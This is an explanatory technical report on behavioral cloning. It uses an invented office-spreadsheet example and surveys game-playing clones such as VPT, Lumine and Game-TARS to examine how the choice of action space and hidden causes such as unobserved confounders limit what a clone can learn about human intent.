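# How the Choice of Action Space Limits What a Behavioral Clone Can Learn from People

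## What a behavioral clone is and how an action can be written down

Behavioral cloning trains a model to act by having it predict what a person did. Researchers record someone performing a task, pair what the person saw at each moment with what the person did next, and fit a model to the pairs by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer. The resulting model is called a behavioral clone, or clone, and the person recorded is called the demonstrator. Many researchers write "expert" instead of "demonstrator", though the method works the same way on beginners.

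Behavioral cloning began with real-time control skills, which are usually tacit, meaning that people who have them cannot explain them. Michie and Camacho noted in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (1994) that learning programs could still construct working rules from a large enough sample of what a trained operator did. Early trials progressed from balancing a pole to flying a simulated aircraft. *Learning to Fly (Behavioural Cloning)*, a project page from the University of New South Wales, describes how pilots flew a set flight plan while the software logged each control action together with the state of the simulation at that moment. Bain and Sammut reported in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001) that the clones flew but were brittle and hard to understand.

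So from the start, behavioral cloning has used recorded actions in place of reasons the demonstrator could not give. How well this works depends on what the record contains, which someone has to decide before training begins.

### The cloning objective

At each time step t the clone receives an observation, oₜ, such as a picture of the screen, and has to predict an action, aₜ. The action space is the set of actions it can output. A policy, π, assigns a probability to every action in that set, given the observations so far. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible over the recorded steps:

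−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the clone assigned a probability of 0.9 to the demonstrator's action, and 4.6 if it assigned 0.01. The sum is therefore lowest for the policy that assigns the most probability to the actions people took.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft-playing clone with this objective in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The formula includes observations only up to the present, because a clone in use cannot see the future. It also leaves out goals, though a clone often cannot predict well without inferring them. In its announcement of the Minecraft work, OpenAI described cloning as a task that requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it.

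*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, by contrast, as learning from outcomes rather than action labels. Designers define a numerical reward, and training raises the total reward the policy can expect, whichever actions produce it. A clone receives no reward, so its success during training is measured only by how well it matches the demonstrator.

A clone with low error on the recorded steps can still fail in use. Gao and colleagues point out that the training data cover the situations demonstrators got into, and that a clone's small errors can lead it into others. This problem arises in every action space.

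More specifically, a recorded choice leaves out how the person weighed the options. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The imitating model receives only the label "turn right", not the probability of each turn, which it could receive if it were learning from another neural network whose full output the trainers could read. A clone trained on many drivers does learn to output probabilities, but these mostly reflect how often drivers in similar situations went each way. If eight in ten drivers turned right and none of them hesitated, the clone would assign a right turn 80% even though no driver was unsure.

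### Ten seconds of office work, written four ways

The rest of this report uses an invented example. An office worker has an email and a spreadsheet open side by side. The worker reads the email, which contains a revised figure, then sits still for eight seconds. The figure is already selected, so the worker copies it with Cmd+C, moves the pointer towards cell D12 of the spreadsheet, changes direction to D14, clicks there and pastes. The table shows four ways to record what happens from the moment the worker goes still.

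| Form of the record | What it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Key and mouse events at 30 frames a second | Frames 1–240: no input. Frames 241–246: Cmd down, C down, C up, Cmd up. Frames 252–270: pointer moves towards D12. Frames 271–284: pointer turns and moves to D14. Frames 288–291: mouse button down, button up. Frames 298–303: Cmd down, V down, V up, Cmd up. | 303 frames |
| GUI actions | hotkey(cmd, c); click(x, y), at the position of D14; hotkey(cmd, v) | 3 actions |
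| A sentence giving the reason | "The total in D14 is out of date, so I'm replacing it with the figure from the email." | 1 sentence |
| A high-level decision | Correct the total | 1 decision |

The rows differ in granularity, meaning how much behavior one recorded action covers, and in the kind of information they preserve. The event record is almost all null actions, which are time steps without any input, and it preserves the timing and the pointer's movement. The graphical user interface (GUI) actions preserve what the worker did to the two documents but not how the worker did it. The sentence includes a reason that is missing from both the event record and the GUI actions. The decision would be the same if the worker had typed the figure by hand.

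Working systems exist for both of the upper rows. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model trained on screen video at 30 frames a second. Its actions are single key presses, key releases and scroll events, plus the distance the pointer travels in each frame. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds GUI actions for computer-use agents, models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The software starts with a similar stream, typically thousands of low-level events per task, and compresses it by rule. It joins consecutive key presses into a string of text, turns Ctrl+C into one hotkey action, and keeps only the start and end positions of a pointer movement, so it would drop the worker's swing past D12. The finished demonstrations average 18.6 steps.

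In practice, these forms overlap. EvoCUA, whose action list appears in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), can hold down a single key, type a whole text in one action, or move the pointer without clicking.

The office setting is realistic. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune in April that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. Meta later suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had not explained whether it had ever used the data to train a model.

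### Actions, observations and instructions

The action space covers only the clone's outputs. A designer chooses its inputs, the observation space, separately, so a clone that outputs GUI actions might receive one screenshot or an hour of video.

The state of the computer is different from both the observation and the action. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) defines states, observations and actions as three separate sets, for settings where the learner sees only part of the state. For example, after Cmd+C the figure is on the clipboard, which is part of the computer's state, but the screen looks the same. Standard Intelligence had this problem when labeling video, because nobody can identify a copy command until the pasted text appears. FDM-1 receives its earlier actions along with the frames, so its input can include evidence of the copying that the frames don't show.

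The timing of an observation can also reveal the action. A screenshot taken at the instant of a click already shows the pointer on its target, so a clone could predict the click from the pointer's position. Wang and colleagues therefore use a frame from before the pointer began to move.

A task instruction is another input. Their model predicts each action from an instruction, the screens so far and the earlier actions, and the formula in Gao and colleagues likewise has separate symbols for the history and the task. The words "correct the total" in the example could therefore be either an instruction or a high-level decision. If a manager types them for the clone to carry out, they are an instruction, and the clone is given the goal. If the clone has to produce them after reading the email, they are a high-level decision, and the clone has to learn to work out the goal. Two experiments that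 differ in this way test different abilities, even if their action lists match.

### Intent and deliberation

Here, intent means the goal or reason that, had it been different, would have changed later actions even with the same screen. Suppose a second worker reads the same email but wants to keep the old total for the auditors, with the new one next to it. The two recordings can be identical through the pause and the Cmd+C. Then the first worker moves the pointer to D14 and the second moves it to E14, so their difference in goal counts as intent. A difference that would never change a later action, such as whether the worker corrects the sheet out of pride or habit, does not count, though in everyday speech it might.

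Similar definitions exist in philosophy and computer science. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, but she warned that this sense is hard to specify. "Because I was startled" explains why someone knocked over a cup, even though the action wasn't intentional. The swing past D12 raises the same difficulty. "I took D12 for the total" gives a reason for the first movement, while "my hand drifted" gives only a cause, and the mouse trace (the sequence of pointer positions over time) could be the same in both cases.

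Formal definitions separate what an agent intends from side effects. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, includes the case of Louis, who plants a bomb to kill Rufus and also kills Sibella. The definition should not count her death as intended, because it was a by-product. The test is to suppose that an outcome was certain anyway and ask whether the agent would still have had reason to act. If not, the agent intended the outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies this test to a recommender algorithm that shows addictive content. If the person were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would serve the algorithm equally well, so the watching was intended. The worker intended the correct total for the same reason, since if it had been certain, the worker could have left the sheet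 alone. Copying the figure also erased the clipboard's previous contents, but the worker would still have needed to copy and paste if that loss had been certain, so the loss was a side effect.

Applying these definitions requires knowing what the agent values, which a recording of actions does not show. This report uses a narrower definition that requires only a difference that could show up in behavior.

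Deliberation is the weighing that precedes an action, including the options considered and rejected. During the eight-second pause, the worker may have thought about writing back to check the figure or leaving the sheet until Monday. Two workers with the same intent can differ in deliberation if one weighs these options and the other pastes at once. In a record of key and mouse events, deliberation appears at most as a pause, which would look the same if the worker had spent it rereading the email or looking out of the window.

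### Three ways to miss something

The GUI actions in the table include neither the pause nor the swing, so a clone trained on them cannot learn when people hesitate, however large the dataset. The old flight logs had a similar gap because they gained an entry only when the pilot acted. A log of that kind would begin the spreadsheet example at Cmd+C and would preserve the eight seconds only if its entries had timestamps. Fixing this requires recording more, or recording something else.

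In other cases the record contains the information, but training fails to extract it. For example, a clone that receives its own earlier actions can adopt the rule "do what you did in the last frame". On the event record, this rule is right for 239 frames in a row, from the second frame of the pause to the last, and then wrong at frame 241, where the worker's decision first shows. Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had already found causal confusion in benchmark control tasks and realistic driving settings. They found that, counterintuitively, giving a clone more information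 can make it perform worse.

Seven years later the problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists its variants, among them driving models that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each variant has needed its own fix, and none has been shown to work on another variant. The general remedy, asking the demonstrator for the right action in situations that the clone gets itself into, takes a lot of work. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some blame the mismatch between training situations and those the clone later creates. Whatever the cause, a finer record is not necessarily better to learn from, because it preserves the hesitation and increases the number of frames in which copying the previous action is correct.

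The remaining possibility is that the demonstrator knew something the clone can't access when it acts. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver reacts to car horns, but the dataset is purely visual. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) has a starker case, in which imitation is impossible because the imitator never learns the speed limit. In an office, a manager might have explained to the demonstrator by phone that morning that D12 is only a subtotal. A clone can memorize D14 for this one spreadsheet, but it has no basis for choosing a cell in the next one.

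Imitation is sometimes possible despite such gaps. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test, based on a diagram of what causes what, for whether imitation is feasible when the learner and the demonstrator perceive different things. Even when the diagram alone cannot determine this, imitation is sometimes feasible given enough quantitative knowledge of the demonstrator's behavior. Earlier observations can also supply the missing information. If the manager had sent an email instead of phoning, a clone with a long enough history of the screen could have found the answer there.

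*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) shows that when the demonstrator can observe all the hidden factors, the clone's shortfall in performance over T steps is at most T²(2ε/√dim(A) + 2δ). Here ε is the clone's error in fitting the demonstrator, dim(A) is the number of dimensions of an action, and δ falls to zero when the history contains everything relevant that the demonstrator observed. Better training reduces ε but not δ. The actual shortfall may be smaller than this bound, but unless δ is zero, the bound does not guarantee that a clone with a perfect fit to the recorded actions would match the demonstrator's performance.

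*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies a further problem. A demonstrator who already knows the answer never shows how to find it. A clone that did not hear the phone call should ask which cell holds the total, but the worker had no need to ask, so the recordings contain no example of asking. Changing the action space does not supply the missing knowledge, and writing actions as language may add another error. If the worker writes "D14, as she told me on the phone", a clone trained on that sentence learns to cite phone calls it never received.

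## What the action record leaves undetermined about intent

The four records of the office worker's ten seconds differ in length, but a longer record does not necessarily contain more information about what the worker was trying to do. Information theory gives a partial ranking of the records by how much of this information they contain. Let Z be the worker's intent, O everything on the screen up to a given moment, and A the detailed record of the key and mouse events that follow. The mutual information I(Z; A | O) is the amount by which A reduces uncertainty about Z for someone who already has O. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

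### Merging actions never adds information

Software that turns events into GUI actions applies fixed rules, so the coarse record is a function of the fine one, φ(A). Anyone who has the events can work out the GUI actions. The information in the events therefore splits into two parts:

I(Z; A | O) = I(Z; φ(A) | O) + I(Z; A | φ(A), O)

The last term is what the events still add about intent for someone who already has the GUI actions. It can be zero but not negative, which gives the data-processing inequality:

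I(Z; φ(A) | O) ≤ I(Z; A | O)

Suppose half the workers in a dataset plan to update the subtotal in D12 after correcting the total in D14. Four in five of them swing the pointer towards D12 on the way to D14, compared with one in five of the others. Up to the click on D14, the event record contains 0.28 of a possible one bit of information about the plan. The GUI record contains none, because every worker's entry is the same click. If the recording continues long enough to show which workers edit D12, both records contain the full bit. In this case merging only delays the evidence, but the delay still matters if a model must predict the worker's next step in the meantime.

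The inequality concerns the information in a record, which training may fail to extract. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on simulated robot-arm tasks, using scripted demonstrations built to resemble human ones and unlimited new examples. Clones that chose one action at a time almost completely failed on two tasks, while clones that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. Both learned from the same actions at the same granularity, so missing information in the record cannot explain the difference. Park and Levine consider two explanations: choosing more often accumulates more errors, and human-like movements depend on more than the current state.

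A worker's spoken reason, such as "The total in D14 is out of date," can contain more about intent than the recorded events do, because the worker has memories and plans that the keystrokes don't capture. It can also contain less, if the worker is vague or mistaken. A sentence that a model writes after watching the recording cannot contain more about that worker's intent than the recording does, because it is computed from the recording.

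### One phone call, two edits

Now suppose the manager phones the worker in the morning. She is equally likely to ask for the new figure to replace the old total in D14 or to go beside it in E14, where the auditors can compare the two. The email and the spreadsheet look the same in both cases, and the clone has no access to the call.

If the clone assigns probability p to D14, its average loss on this choice, with logarithms in base 2 so that the result is in bits, is

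−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p)

The clone's average log loss is lowest at p = ½, where it is one bit. A clone that assigned 0.9 to D14 would average 1.74 bits, because its confident mistakes would increase the loss more than its confident successes would reduce it. The clone is right half the time whichever cell it picks, and more recordings would not change that. In the terms of *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the call is an unobserved confounder, which cloning assumes to be absent.

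The recording contains the worker's intent, since anyone who knows the two possible requests can tell from the worker's click which one the manager made. I(Z; A | O) is therefore a full bit, but the clone needs that bit before the click.

A finer action space does not remove the uncertainty either. The missing bit falls on one action out of three in the GUI record, and on the frame where the pointer's path first depends on the call in the event record. If everything else in a 303-frame recording were perfectly predictable, the average loss would be about 0.003 bits per frame, so an evaluation that reported only this average would make the clone look nearly perfect.

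Adding the reason to the training labels does not help. Suppose the worker writes one of two fixed sentences, S, before clicking: "She wants the old total replaced" or "She wants both figures". The uncertainty in the sentence and the click together is

H(S, A | O) = H(S | O) + H(A | S, O) = 1 + 0

The clone can now predict the click perfectly from the sentence, but it can predict the sentence no better than it could predict the click before. In use, it would write one of the reasons at random and then click the matching cell, so its stated reason would be consistent with its click but false half the time.

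Written reasons can help when they refer to something the clone receives. If the worker wrote "This sheet is marked as audited, so the old total stays", the label would direct training towards a mark on the screen. The manager could also type her request as an instruction, which would give the clone the missing information as an input. However, a clone may not use the instruction it receives. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* mentions general-purpose robot policies that ignore the instruction and tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint.

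### The claim that keyboard and mouse lose nothing

At the end of their Minecraft paper, Baker and colleagues write that learning with the human keyboard and mouse interface "allows losslessly modeling the entire distribution of human behavior". They do not spell out an argument, but the claim seems to need four premises:

1. Everything a person does passes through the keyboard and mouse.
2. The recorded actions preserve those inputs.
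3. The clone receives everything that the person's actions depended on.
4. The model can represent any probability distribution over the actions.

The first premise is true only of what a player does to the game. Players also move their eyes, speak and write notes on paper, none of which goes through the keyboard. A player who writes down the location of a mine may walk back there an hour later, and the recording will contain the walk but not the note. Many of the online videos do include speech, and in a preliminary experiment Baker and colleagues gave their models the closed captions as an extra input. The models became weakly steerable by text, which suggests that what players said was related to what they did.

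The second premise fails in the system they built. Its action space includes "almost all" of the actions available to players, but it leaves out free typing and sorts each mouse movement into one of 11 bins per axis. Players gave no input in 35% of frames, but early clones chose null actions far more often, in many cases over 95% of the time. The team therefore removed the frames without input from the training data, so the final model learned a distribution without pauses.

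The clone observes only pixels, not sound, so a player who turns round on hearing a zombie seems to turn for no reason. Its images are 128 by 128 pixels, with about 7% as many pixels as the original 640 by 360 frames. Baker and colleagues chose the smallest size at which the game's menus were still legible.

The fourth premise requires the model to capture which keys players press together. Baker and colleagues describe a case where half of the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A model that decides on each key independently can do no better than press each of the four keys half the time, so it produces each real combination only once in sixteen attempts on average. Their final design chooses most keys jointly, though they acknowledge that it still does not model the full joint distribution. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*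 (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) presents a clone that plays many 3D games and avoids the problem by generating eight components of each action one after another, so each can depend on those before it.

Many of these objections are about engineering, and better images, sound and finer mouse bins would answer them. The word "allows" also suggests that the claim is about what the interface makes possible. The paper note and the phone call are harder to answer because they undermine the third premise for any clone whose only source is the computer. Without that premise, the claim can still be true of frequencies. A clone that picks D14 half the time and E14 half the time matches the distribution of the workers' choices exactly, so it is lossless in that sense, but it still puts the figure in the wrong cell on half the spreadsheets.

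### Why prediction might recover intent anyway

The best reply is that a model cannot predict people well across many situations without working out what they want. The mathematics supports this up to a point. If h is the history so far, the best possible prediction is

P(a | h) = Σ_z P(a | z, h) P(z | h)

The best prediction of a person's next action averages the predictions for each possible intent, weighted by how probable the history makes that intent. A model that reaches the lowest possible loss must therefore make the same predictions as one that explicitly infers intent first, whatever its internal workings. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that features trained to predict what people will do next arguably contain the most important information in a scene, but they left the idea to future work.

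There is evidence that prediction can lead a model to represent a hidden trait. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games. The paper used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe did significantly better on the trained model than on a randomly initialized one. The chess model was given no skill labels, but estimating skill helped it predict moves.

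This supports the reply for traits that show repeatedly in the history. Skill affects many moves, while the phone call affects one click and leaves no earlier trace. If h contains nothing about the call, P(z | h) stays at one half and the best prediction is still no better than chance. Low loss also doesn't require a model to separate intents that lead to the same actions in every situation it has to predict. How much a model can learn about intent from prediction therefore depends on the situations in the dataset. For example, recording the worker on days with and without an audit would reveal more about intent than recording the same edit a thousand times.

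### When the cause is on the screen

A clone can misidentify why a demonstrator acted even when the true causes are among the variables it observes, as de Haan and colleagues assume in their account of causal confusion. In their example, a clone learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the clone brakes.

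"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces results from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A clone with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than a clone without it. But when driving, the clone with the history covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This considerably weakens the argument that a model must learn people's intent to predict them well, because the better predictor had apparently learned less about why people acted. Good prediction requires learning intent only if there is no easier way to predict, and it may be impossible to tell from the recordings alone which method the model uses.

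De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs more than recordings. With n observed variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes for the expert's actions. They train one network to act on any of these sets, then narrow the choice by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the policies act and measuring their rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* avoids this interaction in a special case by assuming that the misleading variable is the previous action.

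Scale may also help. Yue and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of gameplay and found that larger models and more data produced more causal policies, meaning policies that relied more on the signals players were responding to. They kept previous actions in the input because the clone behaved more like a person with them, for instance by holding a key down over several frames. The clone copied those actions heavily when they had little data and no separate action decoder, and much less once they used more data and added a decoder.

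Park and Levine's results are less encouraging. In two of their tasks, a larger dataset from the same distribution led to slightly worse performance, and models four times larger did not remove the effect. The two teams studied different problems, and Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setting. Yue and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect large clones to use the right parts of the screen, but it does not apply to the phone call, because the call does not appear on the screen.

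### When a clone treats its own action as evidence

A hidden cause of the expert's actions also leads to errors after the model's first guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on the prize's location, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. It also learns that the expert always finds the prize in the box they open.

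In use, the model opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it applies a rule that holds for the expert's choices to its own. If θ is the prize's location and a is the opened box, the model computes P(θ = a | a) = 1. The correct value is P(θ = a | do(a)) = ½, where "do" marks an action that the model chose without knowing θ and that therefore gives no evidence about θ.

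The same would happen in the office. After the clone picks E14 by chance, its history includes entering the figure in E14. Among the workers, that history occurred only when the manager had asked for both figures. The clone may therefore go on to add a note for the auditors, even though nobody requested one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in text, where a language model that is unsure who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell" and then treats Maxwell as the author in later sentences.

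Ortega and colleagues assume that the expert knew something relevant that the model never observes, and that the model conditions on its own past actions as if the expert had taken them. The resulting bias remains however large the model and the dataset are. Their solution relies on expert corrections while the model acts. They wrote that learning to avoid the bias from recordings alone was an open problem. The bias shrinks when the observations are rich enough to identify the task.

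In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ask whether a learner can recover if it gets feedback from its environment. They assume that the hidden context stays fixed throughout an episode, that a long enough history eventually identifies it, and that early mistakes are reversible. In one test, the learner must find the one correct lever out of five, and it gets a noisy signal after each pull. An idealized cloning learner applies Bayes' rule exactly but treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. In some settings it keeps repeating its first random choice, so even after 2,000 pulls it is right only a fifth of the time. A learner that avoids this misattribution matches the expert wherever the signal contains any information.

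When a learner trains on its own behavior with an expert's corrections, its long-run average shortfall is provably at most εH, where ε is the error that remains in the long run and H is the performance lost while recovering from a mistake. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, including those at the start, and for some problems the shortfall is about that large. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, giving the clone five steps of history made its performance drop sharply. A learner that received corrections from the expert had no comparable drop.

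If the spreadsheet turned red whenever a figure went into the wrong cell, it would meet these assumptions, and a suitably trained learner could undo its mistake. If nothing on the screen reacts, the learner cannot identify the manager's request from the history, and the guarantee does not apply. Swamy and colleagues also argue that preventing this kind of repetition requires interaction with the environment, so purely offline remedies lack strong guarantees. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports partial success using causal analysis to select a clone's inputs. When the hidden factors changed at run time, methods without this step almost never succeeded, while the causal methods retained significantly more of their performance. The causal version of cloning still got substantially worse as tasks became longer and more complex.

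A model can also choose badly because it infers who is acting. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among random players who won, two thirds began with a heart, because few of those who began with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model that acts by predicting what winners did will therefore usually begin with a heart, although choosing three diamonds would win every time. In effect, its first choice suits a player who will play the later rounds as badly as the people in its data. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own actions leads to optimal play. The retraining fixes the problem by making the model act less like the people it was trained to predict.

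### When behavior is known completely

Even if there were no hidden causes and no prediction errors, a person's behavior would not fully determine the reasons for it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes that an observer knows a person's policy π exactly, including what the person would do in every possible state. It describes the person using a reward function R, which contains the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behavior and includes every bias and limitation. The pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

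A policy π is consistent with every reward function, because for any reward there is some planner that produces π. The worker who corrected the total may have wanted it correct and acted sensibly, or may have wanted it wrong and consistently chosen the worst means to that end. Both accounts predict the same action in every situation, so recording more varied situations cannot distinguish them or force a model to infer the worker's intent.

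Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not identify their intent. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of the person's preferences and the planner that turns them into actions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, assuming a reasonable programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Reversing both the preferences and the planner then explains the same behavior with a program of about the same length. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, including one in which the person has no preferences and the planner just outputs the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than these, based on arguments about how much detail an account of human biases needs.

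The result is less of a problem for intent as this report defines it. An observer who knew the complete policy would know how the worker's later actions would differ in every situation, which is all the narrower definition requires. The ambiguity matters when a clone is supposed to serve the worker's goals better than the worker does. If the worker regularly rounds figures down, a clone can reproduce the habit without anyone knowing whether it is a mistake or a preference, but deciding whether the clone should correct the habit requires knowing which it is.

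Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People can judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. An observer who asks the worker for a reason still needs them, because the answer is one more piece of behavior. It reveals a preference only if the observer assumes that the worker knows the reason and is willing to give it.

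## Keystrokes and key states

Recording software can store keyboard input as key events or key states. A key event records which key went down or came up, and when. A key state lists the keys that are down during one frame. When the office worker copies the figure over six frames, the event record gains four entries. The state record gains six, one per frame, which might be Cmd, Cmd+C, Cmd+C, Cmd+C, Cmd, nothing.

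Most game-playing clones output key states, because tapping a key and holding it often do different things. Exact times of key presses and releases can always be converted into key states, but key states lose whatever happens within a frame. *Lumine* (2025), ByteDance's account of a clone that plays the role-playing game Genshin Impact, reports that players can release a key and press it again in about 40 milliseconds. Lumine's key states last 33 milliseconds, short enough to show that gap. States of 50 milliseconds, which several other game clones use, could turn two quick taps into one long press.

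### What the keys leave out

A key record preserves the order of actions, including mistakes and repairs. Suppose the worker types the new figure by hand as 4810, then presses Backspace three times and types 180. The finished cell contains only 4180, while the key record also shows the slip and how the worker fixed it.

A record of keystrokes doesn't include their target. Cmd+V is the same two keys whether the user pastes a figure into cell D14, cell E14 or a reply to their manager. In Genshin Impact, F picks a flower, opens a chest or starts a conversation, depending on what is nearby. The screen usually shows which effect a key will have, so a clone that receives the screen as input can learn what the key does in each situation, but it needs examples of each.

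The same key can also do different things in different programs. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes another ByteDance model trained on hundreds of games, reports that the model tended to press keys that were common in its training data even when they were invalid in the current game. For example, it might press Space to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow. The developers therefore swapped keys at random in the recordings and described each new assignment in the prompt. This forced the model to learn jumping separately from its usual key, using descriptions that the key record alone does not contain.

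### From one game to many

VPT, the Minecraft clone that Baker and colleagues trained in 2022, chose keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. It learned from about 70,000 hours of online video that a second model had labeled with actions. A proficient player can make a crafting table, an early item, in about 50 seconds, or 970 actions. In an hour of play, or 72,000 actions, VPT made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, while hired players made 5.44. Clones of this design made none until they had trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

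After further training on a narrower dataset of players who had ten minutes to build a house, the clone made 213 times as many tables and started making stone tools. Starting from 0.19 tables an hour, that increase would be to about 40 an hour, seven times the hired players' rate. Players rarely need so many, so the clone had probably learned more about how to make tables than about when to make them.

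Making a diamond pickaxe takes proficient players more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. To train an agent to make one, Baker and colleagues started from a cloned model and used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item along the way. The agent made a pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialized model earned almost no reward, so cloning had provided a useful starting point, but the goal came from the reward.

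Several newer models use keyboard and mouse actions and train on far less recorded play. Yue and colleagues' clone, Pixels2Play, runs in real time on a consumer graphics card. *TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model that splits a task into short instructions with a small controller that presses the keys.

| Model | Key states or actions per second | Recorded human play | Result |
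|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, by Baker and colleagues | 20 | About 70,000 hours | 0.19 crafting tables an hour before further training |
| Pixels2Play, by Yue and colleagues | 20 | Over 8,300 hours | Plays simple stretches of DOOM, Quake and two Roblox games |
| *Lumine* | 30 | 1,731 hours, then about 215 hours with instructions or written thoughts | Finished a one-hour mission in 56 minutes (new players 78, experts 53) |
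| *Game-TARS* | 10–20 | Over 20,000 hours | 72% success on Minecraft exploration and object tasks, 55% on menu tasks, 66% on combat |
| TaskFrame, by Wang and colleagues | 20 | About 100 hours for the controller | 51% success on Minecraft combat tasks |

The tests differ too much to rank the models. Yue and colleagues, for instance, judged their own clones' play without knowing which model they were watching, used the best of three runs, and generally preferred the largest model. *Game-TARS* reports that training on other games raised Minecraft success from 42% to 65%, so some of what a model learns from keystrokes carries over between games.

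The newer models also rely on more than keystrokes. After the first stage of training, mainly on pairs of images and actions, Lumine readily picked up objects and fought nearby enemies but had trouble breaking off to go somewhere specific. Training on 200 hours of play with written instructions raised its success rate on simple tasks above 80%. That version completed 10 of 15 test runs of the one-hour mission, often failing because an enemy or a puzzle drew it away from the main objective. A version that also wrote down its reasoning completed 14.

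Yue and colleagues saw a similar problem in a Quake maze, where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without an instruction, their clone consistently failed to press all three. It succeeded much more often when they gave it the instruction "press the red button". They explain that skipping a button changes the demonstrated behavior only slightly. A clone can therefore match nearly every frame of the recordings and still miss the few that show the player's goal.

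TaskFrame's controller avoids this problem because it receives the goal as an input. It trains on windows of 21 frames, about one second, each taken from a stretch of play with a single short instruction. It learned from only about 100 hours of play, which suggests that learning to press the right keys takes fairly little data once something else supplies the goal. The tests were also fairly easy, since the animals in the combat tasks appeared a few blocks from the agent.

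### Why copying the last action scores well

The copycat problem gets worse as time steps get shorter, because a larger share of actions repeat the previous one. If a player changes keys twice a second, 18 of every 20 actions are repeats at 20 frames a second, and 58 of every 60 are repeats at 60 frames a second. *Game-TARS* reports that over 90% of the actions in its recordings are repeats, though the share varies between games.

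The developers of Game-TARS tested how much this matters by training two versions of the model and comparing them on more than 100,000 recorded steps. The version with the ordinary loss predicted 59% of all actions correctly, but only 12% of those where the action changed. For the other version, they gave repeats less weight:

−Σₜ ωₜ log π(aₜ | history), where ωₜ = (½)ᵏ⁻¹

Here k is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, including the current one. A new action has full weight, its first repeat has half, and the next a quarter. This version correctly predicted 47% of all actions and 39% of changes. It played better despite its lower overall accuracy, with combat success rising from 14.5% to 22.2%, although success on exploration and object tasks barely changed.

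This remedy has drawbacks. All 240 frames of the office worker's pause together count for less than two ordinary frames, so mistakes about how long people wait barely affect the loss. A model that minimized the weighted loss exactly would also release keys too soon. Suppose a player has held a key for ten frames and has a 1% chance of changing something in the next frame. The weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts a 91% chance of a change. The trained model was presumably far from this minimum, since many Minecraft tasks require holding a key for seconds.

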